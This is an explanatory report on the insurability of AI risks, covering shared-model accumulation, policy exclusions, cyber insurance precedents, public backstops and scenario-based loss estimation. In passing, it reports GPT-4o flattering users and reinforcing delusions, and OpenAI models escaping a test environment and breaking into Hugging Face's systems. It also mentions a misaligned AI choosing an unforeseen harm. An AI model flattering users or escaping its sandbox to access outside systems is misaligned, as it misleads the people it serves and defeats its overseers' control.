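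The insurer must hold capital for the part of that loss above its expected claims. Suppose the capital costs 8% a year, the gap between the 12% return on shares and the 4% risk-free rate in the earlier reinsurance example. The last column leaves out expenses.

| What the insurer covers | Expected claims per policy | 1-in-250-year loss, all policies | Capital charge per policy | Price per policy |
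|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only exist | $10,000 | $127 million | $200 | $10,200 |
| Ordinary and shared failures | $10,000 | $5 billion | $39,200 | $49,200 |
| Ordinary failures, with shared ones excluded | $7,500 | $99 million | $200 | $7,700 |

Sharing a model leaves the expected loss unchanged but makes full cover nearly five times as expensive. An insurer would rather exclude shared failures because adding them to a policy raises its price by $41,500 to cover an expected loss of $2,500 (bottom row). In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than two thirds of companies said they would pay at least 10% extra for AI cover, but the increase needed here is much larger than 10%.

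In this example, the correct accumulation multiplier is 4.9. If ordinary claims halved, the correct price would fall by only 7%, because almost all of the price pays for capital. An insurer that kept the multiplier at 4.9 and halved everything else would charge about half of what it needed.

The 8% charge on the whole $4.9 billion is a maximum. A large insurer could use the same capital to back hurricane policies, because a hurricane and a model failure are unlikely to strike in the same year. Selling more AI policies would not help, though. Xu and colleagues show that when a shared failure has probability q, the variance of the average loss per policy never falls below

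q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²

however many policies there are. Here that is a standard deviation of about $35,000 per policy, compared with $1,000 for 10,000 independent policies.

The usual capital measures can also understate the risk of a shared failure. With that failure included, the 1-in-100-year loss is about $98 million, lower than the $124 million for independent claims. The model fails less than once in 100 years on average, so its failure doesn't affect that figure, and ordinary claims are rarer than in the independent case. The 1-in-250-year loss can miss the failure too. It is $5 billion if the insurer puts the annual chance of the failure at 0.5%, but about $115 million at 0.3%, and telling those two chances apart would take centuries of data. An insurer that used the lower estimate might hold almost no capital against an event that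 would ruin it.

### How one failure could reach many customers

The 0.5% and the half are invented figures, but businesses do depend on a few models. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide more than 80% of the AI models that businesses build on. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind them.

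Shared failures can happen without a breakdown. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, but withdrew the update about a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. A provider can also retire a model, or a government can restrict it, as the Trump administration did to two Anthropic models in 2026. A court ruling that widens developers' liability would also cause accumulation, because it would raise the cost of claims for every insurer at once. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

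Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup from another provider, both of which reduce the risk. Trout and colleagues think these arrangements would stop one provider's failure from disabling every application that uses it. That is plausible for an outage, which everyone notices. A backup is much less useful when a model keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers, because nobody knows when to switch.

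### What insurers cover now

Most insurers have not priced the risks of AI agents. According to the insurance broker Aon, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent": it comes from ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. For example, an insurer that covers professional mistakes may have to pay when an AI agent makes one.

Insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from those policies. ISO, which writes standard policy wording and collects claims data, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have applied to use AI exclusions, and reports that state regulators approved over 80% of these requests. Insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved; AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own. ISO's parent company, Verisk, is considering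 more exclusions for AI agents.

Exclusions can be worded very broadly. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a customer could then lose its cover because an opposing lawyer mentioned AI in a lawsuit, even if AI had caused no harm. A narrower exclusion may be fairer but harder to apply. If a policy excludes only losses from a fault in the provider's model, someone has to work out whether the model or the customer's own settings caused the loss, which Trout and colleagues warn is often impossible without detailed technical logs.

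Disputes can also arise over how many events have happened. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the two towers of the World Trade Center were one event or two. In the example above, insurers could argue over whether 5,000 claims from one faulty model are one loss, subject to a single limit, or 5,000 losses, each with its own limit.

Ordinary policies can also unintentionally leave AI agents uncovered. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security officers who reviewed the incident advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the policy may not pay for losses caused by an agent acting on its own.

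Insurers that sell AI-specific cover offer small amounts. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and CSIS gives the same limit for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright case. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover of that size doesn't exist.

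According to the National Law Review, Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its planned share offering that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate," might be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is not an estimate, since companies have reason to list every risk in these documents to avoid being sued by investors over one they left out. But it is consistent with the coverage limits that insurers offer.

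The uninsured risk then moves to customers. OpenAI's standard business contract limits its liability to a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and other providers have similar terms. Copyright claims are the main exception. A firm that pays $50,000 a year for a model and suffers a $1 million loss could recover at most $50,000 from the provider.

### A map of what is insurable

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI failure or attack with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They sorted the risks into four tiers:

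1. **Insured.** Several insurers openly offer cover for false statements by AI, copyright claims, data leaks and models that become less accurate over time.
2. **Silent.** Older policies may or may not pay. Examples are attacks that run up a company's computing bill and employees' unapproved use of AI.
3. **Excluded.** An insurer has chosen not to cover the risk in a particular kind of policy, although another insurer may sell cover for it.
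4. **Outside ordinary private insurance.** This tier has three members. An agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages out is easy to trick into leaking the data, and the remedy is to remove one of those abilities. A company that lies about its use of AI is committing a deliberate act, which insurers have never liked to cover. The failure of a model that many customers share is the only one Leung and colleagues consider a new problem for insurance.

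Leung and colleagues found no product that covers a shared model failure across many policyholders. Private insurance depends on losses being independent and premiums being affordable, and in their view a shared failure meets neither condition. The $49,200 price in the example above illustrates the affordability problem, although they do not calculate a price themselves. They add that an insurer can identify a hurricane by name and measure its wind speed, but there is no agreed scale for how severe a model's fault is.

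The map records what insurers advertise rather than what they pay. Three people coded each product from public material, and Leung and colleagues say that reading the contracts would produce far fewer entries in the first tier. Where insurers took a visible position, 53% of entries were offers of cover. A Geneva Association table shows much less cover, with 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type marked as excluded. That table is limited to eight ordinary types of corporate policy, while Leung and colleagues also count 14 specialist products with low limits.

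Insurers also do not concentrate on the most common harms. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the map with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered models' loss of accuracy over time, which appeared in none of the incidents. Three covered fraud with faked video or audio, the most frequent recent problem. Companies rarely publicize a slow decline in accuracy, so the lack of reports does not prove it is harmless.

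### The cyber insurance precedent

Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world, and victims claimed on policies that had not been written with cyberattacks in mind. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over about $1.4 billion. The insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war, lost on appeal in 2023, and settled in January 2024. In 2019 the Lloyd's of London insurance market ordered its members to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. CSIS wants American regulators to require the same for AI.

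Such an order shows where the gaps are but does not fill them. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a standard product. Worldwide premiums have only recently reached $16 billion, according to Trout and colleagues, and insurers pass about half of that to reinsurers. Insurance pays for an estimated 1% to 10% of all cyber losses.

The closest precedent for a shared model failure is the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in thousands of organizations. Trout and colleagues estimate American losses in the tens of billions of dollars. If the total was $30 billion and insurers paid 1% to 10% of it, they lost $0.3 billion to $3 billion. The insurance market could withstand the outage partly because it had not insured most of the damage.

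CSIS understates cyber risk when it argues that AI is more dangerous for insurers because a fault in an AI model automatically reaches other companies that use it, while a cyber breach at one company does not automatically reach others with the same software. CSIS itself cites the CrowdStrike outage, in which one fault hit many companies, and malware in 2017 also spread far beyond its first targets. The stronger difference is that insurers have more experience with cyber risk. They have been modelling the loss of a major cloud provider for years, and Lloyd's has worked with the Centre for Risk Studies at Cambridge University on scenarios that include an attack on the American power grid. Trout and colleagues want equivalent scenarios for AI, each with estimated 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year losses.

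Better underwriting can significantly reduce ordinary cyber losses. The best quarter of large American cyber insurers consistently had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) more than 20% below the market's. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. But the academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that most cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security. AI insurers will be tempted to do the same.

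### Could $100 billion of damage erase trillions?

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of American output over five years. They expect most of the loss to come from the reaction, as insurers withdraw cover, companies stop using AI, governments impose new restrictions, and investors pull out.

Trout and colleagues use the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 as their main historical example. In 2026 dollars, they put the lives lost at $14 billion, the property destroyed at $42 billion, and the total loss, including lost output, at about $150 billion. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies after the attacks. Airlines and builders then could not meet the insurance requirements in their loans, and major projects stopped until the government stepped in.

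The total is therefore 2.7 times the direct damage. At the same ratio, an AI disaster that did $100 billion of direct damage would cost about $270 billion in total. A total of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30. Their figures for Covid-19 in the United States give a ratio below 2, since direct health losses made up more than $10 trillion of the $20 trillion total. The withdrawal of insurance hurt the economy in 2001, but Trout and colleagues say that most of the loss came from frightened consumers.

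They also point to two cyber scenarios that the Cambridge centre published in 2014 and 2015, the second with Lloyd's. In scenarios like these, lost output in North America and Europe reaches trillions of dollars over five years. But the 2015 scenario is an attack on the power grid, and a blackout stops factories and shops directly. That scenario is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people lose confidence in a technology while the power stays on.

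Still, AI is a much larger part of the economy than the businesses that lost terrorism cover in 2001. Trout and colleagues report that technology companies were expected to spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If a disaster stopped that spending for five years and nothing replaced it, the economy would lose $2 trillion of demand. Some of the workers and money would surely move elsewhere, and some companies would resume building sooner. A loss of several trillion dollars is therefore possible if the disaster ends the AI boom, but that figure is probably about ten times too high as a general estimate for a disaster that does $100 billion of damage.

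An insurer would pay for very little of the lost output, because policies cover specified damage and legal claims. A premium can therefore leave out lost output, but a government should count it when deciding how much to spend on preventing the disaster.

### Do the warnings help to sell insurance?

The companies that warn about these losses often have something to sell. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures AI agents, and several of Trout's co-authors work for insurers or brokers. The company estimates that the United States could lose about $200 billion of output over a decade if insurers fail to support AI. It got this figure from an International Monetary Fund forecast by lowering the country's AI readiness score from 0.77 to 0.71 in one case and raising it to 0.79 in the other. The calculation doesn't show that insurance would change the score by that much.

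Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand", as customers pay to get back cover that their ordinary policies used to include. Hindustan Times reports that insurers see AI as an opportunity to sell specialist products. Insurance also helps AI companies reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk, even if the policy covers only a small part of the possible loss.

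Some of the alarm may be marketing, especially the large round figures for lost output, which rest on assumptions chosen by people in the business. Marketing is a less likely explanation for the concern about accumulation, since anyone can check that arithmetic and an insurer that excludes AI is turning down premiums. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, also earns money when companies buy insurance, yet it called the exclusions a "backward step" and promised to direct clients elsewhere.

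Trout and colleagues cite shared failures as a reason to build an AI insurance market, but they recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the model provider for now. A company that buys a policy because it fears such a failure may find that the policy excludes those losses.

### A mutual insurer and a public backstop

Trout and colleagues think private insurers can absorb AI catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. For larger ones they propose several layers of coverage. Ordinary insurance would pay first, followed by a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, in this case the leading AI developers. The government would cover losses above that.

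According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues suggest a private insurance layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would give them a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' mistakes. Nuclear operators own such an insurer, which inspects their plants and charges less for better safety. But because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, each would owe a large share of any loss. Five equal members would each owe $4 billion for a $20 billion disaster. The disaster might also frighten investors away from the whole industry, making that money harder to raise.

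CSIS points out that the nuclear model would need changes for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, while companies have connected AI models to millions of business processes. Somebody would have to decide whether a given set of losses counted as one AI catastrophe. CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance the type of failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the catastrophe, so that courts do not spend years on the question as they did in the Merck case. CSIS would prepare the backstop now but wait for loss data before setting its terms.

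Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to arrive last of six possible arrangements. Some providers already accept some liability in their contracts, and customers can spread their work over several models. Mutuals and other jointly owned insurers could follow, then pools of reinsurers and catastrophe bonds. A public backstop could bear the largest losses, but no disaster has yet forced a government to create one.

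The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the backstop will be necessary. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never be used and would cost nothing.

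That reply repeats a mistake from the debate over nuclear liability, where defenders of the limit said it was no subsidy because no accident had exceeded it. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion AI disaster, and private insurers and the mutual would pay the first $20 billion. The government's promise to pay the rest has an expected cost of $980 million a year, even in years without a disaster. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could charge AI companies premiums for this promise and also demand better security and more openness in return. To set a fair premium, officials would still need to estimate the disaster's probability.

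## Written scenarios of AI disasters: turning descriptions into loss estimates

Every year, the US Treasury writes a detailed account of an imaginary terrorist attack, and insurers must estimate what they would have to pay and report it to the Treasury. The Treasury does not collect estimates of how likely the attack is. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to run a similar exercise for AI.

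### The terrorism data call

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the attacks of September 11 had driven insurers out of the market. The act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and in return the government shares the largest losses. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the current terms. An insurer pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums on the relevant policies, and the government pays 80% of the rest. Federal payments start only if the whole industry's losses for the year exceed $200 million, and they stop when those losses reach $100 billion.

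Insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few large terrorist attacks for that. Since 2017 Treasury has therefore included an invented attack in its annual request for data, known as the data call. The scenario changes every year (Federal Register, 2026).

The latest exercise uses the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026). In its scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The blast wrecks eleven of them. At the same moment, malware shuts down a large cloud provider across the country. Treasury specifies how much of each building the blast destroys at each distance and what share of the workers die. It also specifies that a quarter of cloud services return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and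 the rest after a week. Insurers leave lawsuits, fines and ransoms out of their estimates.

Insurers estimated their losses at about $14.6 billion, of which the government would pay $4.8 billion. The explosion accounts for only about $1.6 billion, and nearly all the rest comes from businesses that lose income while the cloud is down. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the recovery times that Treasury chose. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, cost $1.5 billion.

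Treasury told each insurer to assume that the malware hit whichever cloud provider would cost that insurer the most, so insurers whose customers use different providers priced different attacks. This pushes the $14.6 billion total too high as an estimate for one event. On the other hand, the total excludes small insurers, which did not take part, and lawsuits, which could be expensive.

Carpenter and colleagues (2026) point out that the exercise is cheap, since the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. It also covers almost the entire industry, because all but the smallest insurers must take part. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants releases a lot of radioactive material and causes losses above $240 billion, more than twice what the programme covers.

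However, the form has no box for the probability of the attack. Insurers estimate only what they would pay if it happened. Calculating an expected loss also requires a frequency, and the terrorism exercise is no precedent for estimating one.

### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has thought of. It calls the last group *solus Deus scit*, Latin for "God alone knows". An event can leave that group only if somebody imagines it or it happens.

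An imagined disaster without a probability is a case of Knightian uncertainty. An unimagined one is worse, because there is nothing to attach a probability to. Carpenter and colleagues propose to deal with both problems by repeating a fixed round of work:

1. An agency writes a scenario. The agency could be a government office, a non-profit organization or an insurer.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost.
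3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have already happened.
4. The agency combines the expected losses from observed and imagined disasters into one estimate.
5. It publishes the scenario and the figures, then starts again.

Each scenario is a chain of events that records whether a person, an AI system or nature acts at each step. In one example, a terrorist gets instructions for a nerve agent from an AI model, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. A good scenario contains at least one step where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In this example, someone could have noticed the request to the model or checked the laboratory. Including such steps gives the scenario some value even to a reader who does not believe the probability assigned to it.

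Specific details make a scenario's losses easier to estimate but its probability harder to interpret. The chance that terrorists will attack Ashburn at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. An underwriter has to estimate the chance of *an attack of this kind*, and somebody must decide which attacks count. Hurricane modellers avoid the problem because each simulated storm represents a known share of all possible storms. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details of a scenario matter for estimating its frequency and cost.

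### What an analyst without scenarios leaves out

The model behind the proposal is a standard one from insurance, the *compound Poisson process*. Disasters of a given kind arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a year. Each costs a random amount Z with mean ξ. If N(t) disasters happen in t years, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

and the expected total is the expected number of disasters times their mean cost, or λtξ. For the imaginary AI service, λ is 1/500 and ξ is $20 billion, which gives $40 million a year.

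Now consider an analyst who writes no scenarios but might think of the disaster anyway. Call the probability of that π. With probability π the analyst's estimate includes λξ, and otherwise it includes nothing for the disaster, so on average it includes πλξ. The average shortfall is

λξ − πλξ = (1 − π)λξ

This is the main result of *Dark Speculation*. If π is 0.25, the shortfall for the imaginary service is 0.75 × $40 million, or $30 million a year. That figure is an average across analysts, since one in four includes the full $40 million and the other three include none of it. With several kinds of disaster, the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls for each kind.

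Omitting the disaster distorts the risk load even more. The variance of yearly losses from disasters is λ(σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of the cost of one disaster. If a disaster always costs $20 billion, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $890 million. Analysts who overlook the disaster would get about $0.7 million, based on ordinary incidents alone.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that people may get better at imagining disasters without any formal exercise. If so, π rises over time and writing scenarios is most useful early on. For AI, π probably varies a lot by subject. So many people have already described a pathogen designed with AI that π must be close to 1, and at 0.9 the shortfall would be only $4 million. Scenario writers are more likely to add something new by describing dull disasters, such as a fault in an accounting tool that thousands of companies share.

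Carpenter and colleagues add the expected losses of different categories of risk but average the rounds within a category, which can understate the total. Suppose the agency writes five scenarios about cyberattacks, each with an expected loss of $8 million a year. The average of $8 million is right if all five describe the same attack, but if they describe different attacks, the total should be $40 million, just as a hurricane modeller adds up the expected losses from every storm in the library. If the agency always averaged, thinking of new disasters within a category would not add their losses to the total, even though finding new disasters is the purpose of the exercise.

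### If the underwriters are wrong

The shortfall of (1 − π)λξ uses the underwriters' own estimates of λ and ξ. It is the amount by which an unimaginative analyst's estimate falls below the scenario writers', and it equals the gap from the true value only if the underwriters are right.

The table shows a test of this for the imaginary service, whose true expected loss from disaster is $40 million a year. Like the paper, the test assumes that analysts who think of the disaster use the same figures as the underwriters.

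| Underwriters' estimate | Underwriters' error | Average error of analysts with π = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million (half the truth) | $20 million too low | $35 million too low |
| $40 million (correct) | none | $30 million too low |
| $64 million (1.6 times the truth) | $24 million too high | $24 million too low |
| $160 million (4 times) | $120 million too high | none |
| $400 million (10 times) | $360 million too high | $60 million too high |

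If the underwriters overestimate by more than a factor of 1.6, the analysts who usually overlook the disaster are closer to the truth on average. That margin is narrow, since four commercial hurricane models based on a century of weather data differ by a factor of 1.5 on the same Texas property. Underestimating a disaster may do more harm than overestimating it, which would widen the margin somewhat, but an estimate for an AI disaster could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

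Carpenter and colleagues do consider errors in the estimates. They suppose that underwriters see each loss with a random error that averages zero, which increases the variance but leaves the expected loss the same. If the $20 billion estimate has an error with a standard deviation of $10 billion, the standard deviation of yearly losses rises only modestly, from about $890 million to $1 billion. But this treatment covers errors in the size of the loss, not in its frequency, and assumes that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The errors in the table do not cancel out, because every underwriter could be wrong in the same direction.

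#### Heavy tails

The paper's proof uses a *moment-generating function*, which is the average of e^(sZ) over all possible losses Z, for values of s near zero. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, this average is infinite for any positive s, because e^(sZ) grows faster than the tail thins. The infinity in Weitzman's dismal theorem arises in the same way. Taken literally, the assumption that the average is finite excludes heavy tails, although Carpenter and colleagues write that their framework can handle distributions with enormous extremes.

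The main result multiplies a rate by a mean, so it requires only a finite mean, not the function. It therefore still works for a Pareto distribution with an index above 1, while the variance formula requires an index above 2. The estimated index for cyber losses is below 1, so the shortfall would be infinite unless the agency capped the loss.

#### Nothing to check against

Clark could test the parts of her hurricane model against real storms and claims, but underwriters of AI scenarios have no comparable record of how often disasters happen. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it. A trial could show whether officials learn anything from the scenarios or close a gap in their defences, but not whether the 1 in 500 figure was right.

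### Scenarios that overstate a risk

A vivid story may frighten people into overestimating the probability of the disaster it describes. Carpenter and colleagues call this "hyperanxiety". They imagine a regulator who restricts AI if estimated losses exceed some threshold, and ask what happens when one round produces a greatly exaggerated estimate.

Whether one inflated estimate triggers a restriction depends on how many estimates came before it, because the regulator acts on the average. Suppose earlier scenarios in a category all had an expected loss of $40 million a year, the threshold is $100 million, and frightened underwriters then put one scenario at $1 billion. If it is the fifth scenario, the average jumps to $232 million and the regulator restricts AI by mistake. If it is the twentieth, the average rises only to $88 million. Someone who never heard the story would have avoided the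 mistake in both cases. Averaging over many scenarios would also dilute a correct warning.

In their more hopeful case, the storytellers are anxious but the underwriters are not. This is why Carpenter and colleagues want different people to do the two jobs. If a story becomes ten times as destructive and the underwriters judge it ten times less likely, the expected loss does not change. If they cut the probability by less than that, writers can push up the expected loss by making the story worse. (The paper's formal condition for an improvement cannot hold as printed, because it requires a negative number to exceed a positive one. Carpenter and colleagues presumably mean the size of the fall in probability.)

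There is no evidence yet that underwriters would be so sceptical. They may have practical reasons to prefer a high estimate, which justifies a high premium, or a low one, which helps to sell policies.

Carpenter and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Writers may favour dramatic stories or ones that resemble past events. Disasters may come in clusters instead of independently, for example after hackers discover a new technique. Analysts with a long list of scenarios may come to believe it is complete. Publishing scenarios could also help attackers, and a misaligned AI system might choose a kind of harm that people had not prepared for. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce the last two risks, but it would also prevent outside critics from spotting bad estimates in them.

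### Where the probabilities could come from

#### Asking experts

The largest recent attempt to collect probabilities from specialists is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 people who work on AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own.

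For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to rights or democracy. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

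| Risk | Chance of catastrophe in five years, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions. They gave all 24 at least a 5% chance even with new precautions.

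These figures are hard to turn into an expected loss because the questionnaire puts very different losses at the same level. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe over five years is about 1 in 21 a year. If the catastrophe is a financial loss of $100 billion, the expected loss is about $4.8 billion a year. If it is a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, the loss is $10 trillion and the expected loss is about $480 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and that experts may have pictured different disasters.

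The 24 risks also overlap. For example, an attack with an AI-designed weapon could count under several of them. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But if all 24 risks described the same few disasters, that chance could be close to 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer one.

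Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The experts volunteered and rated only the risks they knew about, so people worried about a subject probably had more influence on its score. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They judge their results to be within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is reasonable agreement for ranking risks, but a tax based on a probability that is wrong by a factor of ten would be wrong by the same factor.

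#### Building the probability from parts

Engineers prefer to calculate the chance of a disaster from the chances of smaller failures, as nuclear engineers do with fault trees. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this is difficult for AI. Unlike a power grid, with its transformers and breakers, a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep changing it, and an advanced system may fail in ways its designers never listed.

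One approach starts from what an AI system can do and access, and traces how each of these could lead to harm in society. Assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. Because there are no records of the worst events, they choose a range for the probability and another for the severity, each perhaps a factor of ten wide.

Ranges avoid false precision, but multiplying them widens the uncertainty. If a scenario has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year and would cause a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, its expected loss is between $10 million and $1 billion a year. That range may be precise enough to rank one danger above another, though not to set a premium. The written assumptions may be more useful than the estimate, because critics can dispute them one at a time.

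#### Models of misuse

In 2025 and 2026 several research groups built quantitative models of how criminals and terrorists might use AI. In general terms, such models divide harm into factors:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modellers estimate each factor without AI, then estimate how much AI would change it. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The yearly harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the yearly attempts per group to 20 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $450 million.

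This method suits crimes that already happen often, because the starting figures come from experience and only the changes have to be guessed. For an attack that nobody has carried out, the starting success rate is a guess as well. The formula also gives only an average, so the modeller still has to decide whether the 90 successes are 90 separate thefts or include one that shuts down a payment system.

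### Two forecasters, four answers

An agency with probabilities from several people has to combine them, and for rare events the method matters a great deal. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual probability of the imaginary $20 billion disaster at 1 in 50 and another puts it at 1 in 5,000.

| How the agency combines the two estimates | Combined probability | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
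| Average of the probabilities | 1 in 99 | $202 million |
| Average of the odds on a logarithmic scale | 1 in 496 | $40 million |
| Average of the probabilities on a logarithmic scale | 1 in 500 | $40 million |
| Average of the waiting times, 50 and 5,000 years | 1 in 2,525 | $8 million |

The highest answer is about 25 times the lowest, although the two forecasters never changed their minds.

The ordinary average is right if the agency thinks one of the forecasters has the correct figure but cannot tell which. The expected loss is then equally likely to be $400 million or $4 million, which averages $202 million. A logarithmic average makes more sense if both forecasters are estimating the same quantity from similar evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Weitzman and Nordhaus had much the same disagreement over whether 22 climate studies were rival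 models or repeated measurements.

Each method has a weakness that someone could exploit. The most alarmed forecaster dominates an ordinary average. If the calmer forecaster changes their estimate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in a million, the average only moves from 1 in 99 to 1 in 100. The same change moves a logarithmic average from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 7,100, and a single forecaster who answers zero reduces it to zero.

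Saeri and colleagues report ordinary averages, which are the right figures for someone who trusts every expert equally and thinks any one of them might be correct. A few very high answers may be pulling those averages up, so an agency that used such a survey should publish the individual answers too.

### Does the AI tail have a price?

In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re argued that it is a mistake to look for a probability for much of the tail of AI losses. It used an example from Daniel Ellsberg, who studied how people choose when they do not know the odds. One urn holds 20 marbles, one of them amber, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20 and anyone can work out a fair bet. A second urn also holds 20 marbles, each either blue or amber, but nobody knows how many are amber, so nobody can calculate a price for the same bet. Gen Re compares the failure of a widely shared AI model to the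 second urn. A computer model will still produce a figure for such a failure, but the figure comes from an assumption.

Gen Re's example is an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million, and $150 million of premiums a year. Ordinary incidents cost a predictable $50 million. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone could tamper with it so that it inserts a hidden weakness into their software. Nobody has a record from which to estimate the chance of that. The insurer does know that the most it could pay is 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion.

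The insurer can reduce that maximum by limiting what each policy pays for losses from a shared supplier. With a limit of $100,000, the maximum falls to $400 million, or 267% of a year's premiums. Reinsurers commonly cap their own share of losses at around 300% of the premiums they receive, so the insurer could fit the event within its reinsurance. The calculation uses the number of customers, the limit and the premiums, but no probability.

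This is good advice for an insurer, but the remaining $400 million can still be priced. Kreps's formula for a reinsurer with a single contract gives a price, using the same returns as before of 12% on shares and 4% on safe bonds.

| Yearly chance of the event | Expected loss | Price of covering $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.04 million | $27.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.4 million | $27.8 million |
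| 1 in 100 | $4 million | $31.0 million |
| 1 in 10 | $40 million | $63.2 million |

A thousandfold disagreement about the probability changes the price by a factor of only 2.3, because nearly all of the price pays for capital. An insurer that is confident the chance is below 1 in 100 can quote about $30 million without settling on a probability, because the contract fixes the worst loss. Without the $100,000 cap, the same calculation for an $8 billion loss gives a price of at least $549 million a year, almost four times all the premiums the insurer collects, so Gen Re is right that insurers have to settle the contract wording before the rate.

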